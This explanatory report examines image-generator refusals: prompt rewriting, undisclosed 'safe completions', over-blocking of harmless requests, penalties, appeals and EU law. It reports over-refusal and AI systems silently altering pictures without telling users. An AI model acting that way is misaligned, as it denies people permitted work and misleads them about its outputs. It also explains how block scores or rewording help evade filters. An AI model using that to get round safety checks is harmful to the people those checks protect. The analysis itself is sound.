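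Chat products could also redraw a blocked picture before replying, much as DALL·E 3 once did with racy ones. If ChatGPT or Gemini does this now, users will see a picture where a developer would see an error. Neither forum post gives enough detail to tell whether this happened.

A fair comparison would require sending the same harmless prompts through both routes many times and recording the wording that reached the drawing model. OpenAI's API provides that wording in a field called "revised_prompt", but a chat user normally sees only the picture.

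### Pictures that arrive changed

A system can avoid a refusal by drawing something else. When DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting removed a public figure's name, the user received a picture of a stranger and no error message. A user who had asked for a famous politician would notice, but one who had asked for a little-known local mayor might take the stranger for a bad likeness.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewording harmless prompts could reduce refusals. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash reword prompts about sexual content and illegal activities, sent the new versions to three systems, and judged by hand whether each version kept the original meaning. The meaning was kept for 66.2% of the prompts about sexual content but only 44.0% of those about illegal activities. Some versions kept the sensitive words and added a safe context, such as education, which usually preserved the meaning. Others replaced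 the sensitive words with vaguer ones, which often changed the meaning.

The last two columns of the table show estimates of how many users would get a picture of what they asked for. The estimates are based on the assumptions that a picture always matches its prompt and that rewritten prompts which lost their meaning were refused as often as the rest.

| Topic and system | Refused before rewriting | Refused after | Picture of the original request, before | After |
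|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 50.5% | 32% | 33% |
| Sexual content, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 7.0% | 64% | 62% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 41.9% | 38% | 38% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 48.0% | 2.0% | 52% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 74.0% | 3.0% | 26% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.0% | 28% | 24% |

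Refusals fell in every row, sometimes sharply, but only one row shows a clear gain in pictures that matched what users asked for. The true gains may be smaller still, because a rewritten prompt that has lost the sensitive part of its meaning is probably more likely to pass. A provider would do better to rewrite only the prompts it would otherwise refuse, since rewriting the rest can only make the pictures worse. These systems are now old, and a newer model might preserve meaning better.

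The thinking mode of Images 2.0 does something similar when it turns a harmful request into a harmless one. OpenAI calls this a safe completion. In the card for Images 2.0, OpenAI doesn't mention any notice telling the user about the change.

Changing a picture without telling the user hardly matters when the user has bad intentions, but it can mislead people whose harmless requests the model misclassifies. A history teacher who asks for a realistic 1930s propaganda poster might receive a bland one with no party symbols. If the teacher doesn't know the period well, the class may learn from an inaccurate picture. A refusal would have been more annoying, but the teacher would have known to look for a real poster.

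Changed pictures also make published results harder to interpret. A test that counts refusals will record the bland poster as a success. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI counts safe pictures without separating requests the model softened from requests that happened to produce a harmless picture. Testers could distinguish the two by asking people whether each picture shows what the prompt asked for and whether the reply mentioned any change.

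### What OpenAI's rules require of the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. When a model doesn't fully comply with a request, it should generally make this clear and explain why. If explaining would cause a problem, for example by revealing dangerous information or a developer's confidential instructions, the model should still make clear that it isn't helping. By this standard, a model that replaces a political poster with a harmless one should say so, even if it explains only briefly.

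OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version has a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. Both are relevant to invented explanations, because a chat model that has no information about why a tool failed should tell the user about that limit.

The rules describe a goal that models don't always meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as a framework for how the company wants models to follow instructions and resolve conflicts. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its API to follow its general principles but doesn't require them to, so an app can hide the reason for a refusal that ChatGPT would have to explain.

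The rules can require a chat model to be honest about a blocked picture, but the model can give the true reason only if the drawing tool reports which stage blocked the picture and under what category. If the monitor's verdict never reaches the model, the most it can tell the club is that a check stopped the poster and that it wasn't given the reason.

### How much a refusal should reveal

The usual argument for vague refusals is that details help people get around the checks. This is clearly true of scores. Suppose a check blocks anything above 2%, and someone's forbidden picture scores 40%. They change the prompt, and the score drops to 15%. The picture is still blocked, but they know that the change helped, and a program could repeat the process until a picture passed. If they had seen only "blocked" both times, they wouldn't have known they were getting closer. Showing the exact words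 or image region that triggered a check would help them in a similar way.

Such a person learns much less from a broad category. Someone who asks for a nude of a classmate already knows that the problem is sexual content, but the volleyball club doesn't, so naming the category helps the club far more.

Whether to tell users which stage blocked the picture is harder to decide. Knowing that the block came at the output stage helps honest users, because it means that their request passed the input checks and another attempt may work, but it helps dishonest users in the same way. The provider can reduce this risk by limiting repeated attempts after output blocks, which it should probably do anyway.

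OpenAI already gives the stage and category to developers, and anyone determined to evade the restrictions can open a developer account. Hiding the same information from ChatGPT users therefore protects against casual misuse at most. That has some value because there are far more casual users, but they are also the least able to work out why a harmless request failed.

There are better reasons for keeping some messages vague. A category can be wrong, and a parent whose family beach picture is labelled "sexual" may reasonably feel accused. The message should explain that the label came from an automatic check that makes mistakes. For biological weapons, even naming the category might confirm that a picture contained something dangerous, so a generic refusal seems justified.

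For most other content, it is better to show the user the stage and broad category. Rando and colleagues reached a similar view about Stable Diffusion's hidden list of blocked concepts. The volleyball club would need only two sentences: "We drew your poster, but an automatic check for sexual content withheld it. The check may be wrong, and your request passed our other checks."

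## What refusals cost users, and what recourse they have

A clear message would tell the volleyball club what had happened, but the club would still have no poster. It could try again, reword the request, complain, or give up and look for a photo. Most controlled experiments on how people react to refusals used text chatbots. For image generators, the evidence comes mainly from workshops, interviews and online complaints.

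### How people react

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with ready-made replies from a chatbot. The replies included equal numbers of correct and false answers. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused none, two or four questions, either with a short reason, such as conflicting information, or without one. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

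Participants liked refusals least, even less than false answers, which they recognised as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when the chatbot refused two questions, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when it refused four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Refusals also didn't make people rate the other answers as more accurate, so a provider can't expect users to see refusals as a sign that the chatbot is careful.

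These refusals were about missing knowledge, not policy. Telling people that a picture broke the rules may well annoy them more, because it can sound like an accusation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier chatbot studies in which curt refusals frustrated people more than informative ones. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), 22 creative writers reacted to refusals of harmless writing requests, and their acceptance of a refusal also depended on its tone and timing.

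*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest source for image tools. It analyses 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments, written up to October 2024, about creative work with six text and image generators. Some users were glad that the checks stopped fake pornography. But users of five of the six tools complained that harmless requests were blocked, such as one for a "headshot", which they thought was refused because the word also has a violent meaning.

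One former user of DALL·E in ChatGPT said they eventually stopped using it because of refusals. After "too many warnings for nothing", they had become afraid of setting off more and stopped trying ideas. A test of over-refusal would miss most of this harm, since it can't count requests that people no longer make.

Reddit posts and app reviews can't show how common such experiences are, because people with a complaint are more likely to write them. In the app reviews studied in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), the most common complaint about moderation was that it blocked harmless prompts (29%), while 6% objected that it let bad content through. The second figure may miss some of the people harmed, since someone whose face appears in another user's fake nude has little reason to review the app.

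*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) reports on the prompts that thirteen queer artists gave DALL·E 3, now superseded, over several weeks of workshops. The system rejected 401 of the 2,092 prompts, or 19%. That rate is probably higher than usual, since many of the artists wanted to find the system's limits. About 74% of the attempts used a prompt that appeared more than once. Some of these were retries after a block, though artists also repeat a prompt to get more versions.

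One artist needed three attempts to get a painting of Oedipus and the sphinx, and guessed that the system was checking the finished picture rather than the prompt. DALL·E 3 checked both. Others found that the system rejected "police" but accepted "police officer". In a statistical model of the prompts, "female" was among the words most associated with rejection. One artist concluded that the restrictions "seem set up to exclude us". The audits of nudity classifiers give some support to the complaint about pictures of women, but these workshops can't separate the effect of a word from the effect of the pictures it produced.

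Artists may also censor themselves before they see any refusal. For *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio (2026) watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3 to depict subjects the artists expected it to stereotype or censor. A Pakistani film artist who wanted a respectful religious scene avoided the word "prophet" and described a silhouette with a camel instead. He feared an offensive caricature more than a refusal, so better error messages wouldn't have helped him.

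People who keep trying after a refusal lose time. In the forum post *OpenAI’s Image Generation Is Becoming Useless*, a user whose night scenes and ships were blocked complains of spending more time fighting the filters than creating. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), users of OpenAI's video app Sora had similar complaints about rules that changed from one day to the next. Many accepted moderation but objected to its opacity, and some invented code words to get past it. Even people with harmless requests can thus learn to evade the checks when the rules are unclear.

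A user who is refused can sometimes get the image from another generator. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) audited several older services and found that Midjourney blocked the least and DALL·E 3 in Microsoft's Bing blocked the most. Every prompt in the audit also returned thousands of results on Google's image search.

### Who gets the blame

When an output check withheld the six aerobics pictures in *API Issue*, the error's type was "image_generation_user_error", even though the prompt had passed the input checks. A developer could easily take that label to mean the user had done something wrong.

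Sometimes the model draws the opposite of what the user asked for. One of the artists in the study by de Groote and Riccio asked for a gay man "fully clothed" and got a shirtless one. The man was reliably clothed only after the artist changed the setting to the mountains in winter. If a check for sexual content had withheld the first pictures, the artist would have received a refusal for nudity even though he had asked for clothes.

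Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* acknowledge that prompts will occasionally produce banned pictures, such as nudes, by accident, and ask users to delete them. But the rules also apply to deleted pictures, and any violation may lead to a ban. The guidelines don't promise that deleting an accidental nude will prevent a ban.

Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that version 6 of Midjourney drew naked women when the independent researcher Tim Boucher repeatedly asked for something as simple as photos of a beach party. Boucher published the finding, and a technology site covered it on February 1, 2024. Less than 24 hours later, Boucher said, Midjourney permanently deleted his account. Thalen's newspaper, the Daily Dot, then got similar pictures from the prompt "beach party photos".

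Midjourney didn't answer the newspaper's questions, so its reason for banning Boucher is unknown. He had made many such pictures and kept going after he knew what the prompts produced, so this wasn't a single accident. But he was reporting a fault in the generator, and a company that bans people for reporting faults will hear about fewer of them.

Under its current rules, OpenAI can warn users, suspend them temporarily or close their accounts permanently. Repeated violations after a warning can lead to closure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, or whether a picture blocked at the output stage counts against the person who requested it. An earlier OpenAI page listed nudity and sexual content among the reasons for deactivation. The current page gives sexual content involving minors as an example, so OpenAI may now treat accidental adult nudity less severely, or it may only have chosen different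 examples.

The danger to harmless users depends on what the provider counts. Take the invented example from the start, in which the system withheld 2.9% of pictures from permitted requests. If every block were a strike, three strikes closed the account, and blocks were independent, then someone who made 100 harmless requests would lose their account with probability

1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ − 100 · 0.029 · 0.971⁹⁹ − 4,950 · 0.029² · 0.971⁹⁸ ≈ 56%

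No provider is known to use this exact rule, and one that did would soon lose most of its customers. But the calculation shows that even a fairly low rate of blocks is too high for blocks to be treated as evidence of bad intent.

Rewording a refused prompt may look like an attempt to bypass safeguards, even when a novelist is just trying five versions of a battle scene. The policies of all 14 tools that Gao and colleagues examined in late 2024 prohibited users from getting around restrictions, and OpenAI still lists attempts to bypass its safeguards as a reason for a warning. Yet providers also tell users to reword. An error message for Google's Imagen 3 advised, "Try rephrasing the prompt."

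The 2024 policies placed most of the responsibility on users. Twelve of the 14 tools made users liable for both their prompts and the resulting images, although users choose only the prompts. Five linked account penalties specifically to problematic content. For example, xAI reserved the right to close the accounts of repeat copyright infringers, and Microsoft's terms for its Image Creator allowed it to block prompts and remove finished images.

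Users often can't tell whether they are being penalized or the generator is malfunctioning. In *Bing image creator every prompt blocked* (2023), a user reported that after one blocked prompt, Microsoft's generator rejected every later one, including a request for an orange with the insides of a watermelon. The cause could have been a suspension, a technical problem or an oversensitive filter.

### Who pays for pictures that never arrive

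Google does not charge for images that Imagen 3 blocks, according to the error message reported in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a forum post by mkcoder. The request was for a close-up of a determined man in a sharp suit. Billing for blocked videos is less clear. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a post about Google's video generator, a user who had read the usage guidelines still couldn't tell whether a video blocked after generation had started would be billed.

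If a provider charges for blocked pictures and blocks 20% of attempts, each delivered picture costs the customer 25% more on average, assuming attempts are independent. The provider also earns money from its own false blocks, which is a good reason not to allow such charges.

Blocked requests can hurt a business even when the provider doesn't charge for them. *Gemini Image Generation* describes a shop that uses a Gemini model to clean up photos of children's clothes laid flat, with nobody wearing them. Between 10% and 20% of its requests returned no picture and no explanation, but the same requests succeeded when the shop tried again. Google's system reported the failed requests as successful at the network level, so the shop's software, which retried only after network errors, didn't retry them. The cause may have been a technical fault rather than a safety check, but without an explanation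 there was no way to tell.

If failures are independent, a shop that needs five pictures per product would be missing at least one picture for 41% of its products at a 10% failure rate, and for 67% at a 20% rate. Someone then has to find the missing pictures by hand or write software to find them.

Developers may also lose customers. Another developer in the discussion that mkcoder started wrote that people rewrite a prompt "at most once". If each attempt independently failed 20% of the time, 4% of customers would see both attempts fail and leave without a picture. The true share would be higher, because some requests fail much more often than others.

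People on subscriptions can lose part of their allowance instead of money. Gao and colleagues quote a ChatGPT user who imagined redoing a message ten times to find the word that triggered the filter, and having few messages left for the actual work. If a provider closes an account, the user may also lose the rest of the subscription. Midjourney gives no refund when it bans someone for trying to use its image editor to break its rules. During a temporary suspension, OpenAI directs refund questions to its support address.

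### Missing pictures in research

Researchers who compare image generators usually analyse only the pictures they receive. If the refused prompts differ from the rest, the comparison can be wrong.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 refused a substantial share of political prompts, particularly those about non-Western countries, even with up to 25 attempts at each. It refused few other prompts, and Imagen 3 returned a picture for every prompt. The main analysis leaves out prompts without a picture, so its DALL·E 3 results are least complete for politics outside the West, where a study of cultural bias most needs data.

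With Nano Banana 2, it is possible to calculate how much the gaps could matter. Dai and colleagues received 4,328 of 5,493 pictures, with an average stereotype score of 3.163 out of 5. If the 1,165 missing pictures had averaged x, the full average would have been

(4,328 · 3.163 + 1,165 · x) / 5,493

Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score of the four generators, but if it had answered every prompt, its score could have been anywhere from 2.49 to 3.55. To reach GPT Image 2's score of 3.49, the missing pictures would have had to average about 4.7, which seems unlikely. An average of 3.42 would have been enough to match Stable Diffusion 3's score of 3.22, so the gap between those two could easily be due to the prompts Nano Banana 2 didn't answer.

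Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing generators only on prompts they all answered. This makes the comparison fair for those prompts, but can't show how the generators would have drawn the others. Retrying until the generator returns a picture fills some of the gaps, but keeps only pictures that passed the check, which may be tamer than what the model usually draws.

### Feedback, support and appeals

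Users who think a block was wrong can usually press a feedback button or write to support. OpenAI's error message in *API Issue* asks developers to send in the request ID. The developer who received it declined, expecting a help bot to discard the complaint. That expectation may be unfair to OpenAI, but a developer who gets dozens of false blocks a day has little reason to report each one.

Only five of the 14 tools in the study by Gao and colleagues clearly described any way to appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeals covered account restrictions, not individual blocks. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users whose pictures were blurred to try a different prompt.

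OpenAI now lets users request a review of a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the notification email. Users who can't access the email can use online forms for warnings and closures. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will restore the account, and its page doesn't specify whether a person or software does the review.

Users who try to reverse a penalty report mixed results at best. One person whom OpenAI had banned over DALL·E pictures wrote on Reddit that getting the account back took five months. In *Account Deactivated*, a July 2026 post, a user describes losing all access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's reply to the appeal upheld a "warning" and closed the case, so it seems to have addressed a different penalty. The post doesn't establish that pictures were involved. Boucher writes that Midjourney sends appeals to another layer of AI, and that the button for notifying the developers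 didn't work when he pressed it. People whose appeals succeed quickly are less likely to post about it, so these cases don't show how often appeals fail.

Human review of individual blocks would be expensive but feasible. Suppose OpenAI's checks blocked 1% of its 4 billion weekly pictures and users appealed 1% of those blocks. At 30 seconds each, about 83 people working full time could handle the resulting 400,000 appeals a week. (The 4 billion is a real figure, but the percentages and review time are assumptions.) For the volleyball club, though, another attempt would nearly always be faster. Human review matters much more for people who have lost their accounts, because they can't try again.

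### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users rights that most of these policies do not. A company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it restricts content or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. An online platform, which also spreads users' content to the public, must generally handle complaints free of charge and may not leave the decisions entirely to software.

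Whether this applies to an image generator depends on what counts as the user's content. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A withheld picture doesn't fit that definition well, since the model made it and the user never received it. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer similarly argued in 2023 that users of large generative models ask for the output but can hardly be said to provide it. On that reading, the Act gives the club no right to an explanation for its missing poster.

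Other lawyers read the Act more broadly, especially when a company builds a generator into a social network or a search engine. The companies' terms offer some support for this reading. In the versions that Gao and colleagues collected, OpenAI defined a user's input and the model's output together as "Content". These terms don't determine what the law means, but they make it a little awkward for the company to argue that the output has nothing to do with the user.

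Users have a better claim to protection when a service suspends their account, because the photos they upload and the prompts stored in their chat history come from them. If OpenAI suspended the club's account over its photo of two players, the club would have a fairly strong case for a statement of reasons. The right to complain is more likely to apply where the service also publishes users' pictures, as Midjourney does in its public galleries and Grok does in its replies on X. A private chat product may count as a host but not a platform, in which case its users would be entitled to reasons but not to this complaints procedure.

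### Which changes would help

The chatbot experiments give some support to telling users the stage and category of a block, because people preferred refusals with reasons. But in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, giving reasons helped little when the chatbot refused four of 18 questions. A system that blocks a novelist's scenes that often needs fewer blocks more than better messages. The reason also has to be true. One of the Reddit users asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and one of the four was blocked. ChatGPT could only reply that it didn't know why, which was better than inventing a reason.

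Separating the user's fault from the model's would make penalties fairer, though nobody seems to have tested whether it changes how people react. A provider could attribute a blocked output to the generator unless the prompt, the upload or a pattern of attempts showed that the user wanted the forbidden picture. It couldn't rely on the prompt alone, because people can disguise a request for blood as one for "red liquid". A few retries shouldn't count as a pattern either, since harmless users also retry.

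The evidence for retrying automatically is better. Dai and colleagues tested Nano Banana 2 with three attempts per prompt. Assuming the order of the attempts made no difference, about 388 prompts failed on the first attempt, and between 245 and 317 of those would also have failed on the second. One automatic retry would have produced a picture for 18% to 37% of the prompts that failed at first, though some of these failures may not have been safety blocks.

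Offering a permitted alternative has the strongest experimental support, but the evidence covers only text. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people a harmless or malicious motive for each question and had them judge eight chatbot exchanges each. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The assigned motives made almost no difference to people's reactions, and people liked full answers best even when the motive was malicious, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to what a provider should allow.

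The successful replies were also deliberately vague and didn't mention that the chatbot was holding anything back. The equivalent for pictures would be softening a poster without telling the user, which can mislead someone such as the history teacher. An honest version would offer a different picture and explain the change. That is closer to what Zheng and colleagues call redirection, so the reduction of more than half may not apply to it.

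*Un-Straightening Generative AI* proposes letting users opt in to less moderation of sexual or violent content, as some search engines do. This would suit artists who draw invented people, but it would be a bad idea for pictures of real people, because the user can't consent for them.

There seems to be no evidence on whether publishing false-block rates makes providers reduce them. But without the rates, outsiders can't tell whether any of the other changes worked. The rates needn't be difficult to measure. Suppose a check blocks 1% of all pictures, and people review a random 1,000 of the blocked ones and find that 900 were permitted. The check then wrongly blocks about 0.9% of permitted pictures. At 30 seconds per picture, the review would take one person a little over eight hours. A random sample is better for this than appeals, which come only from people who complain.
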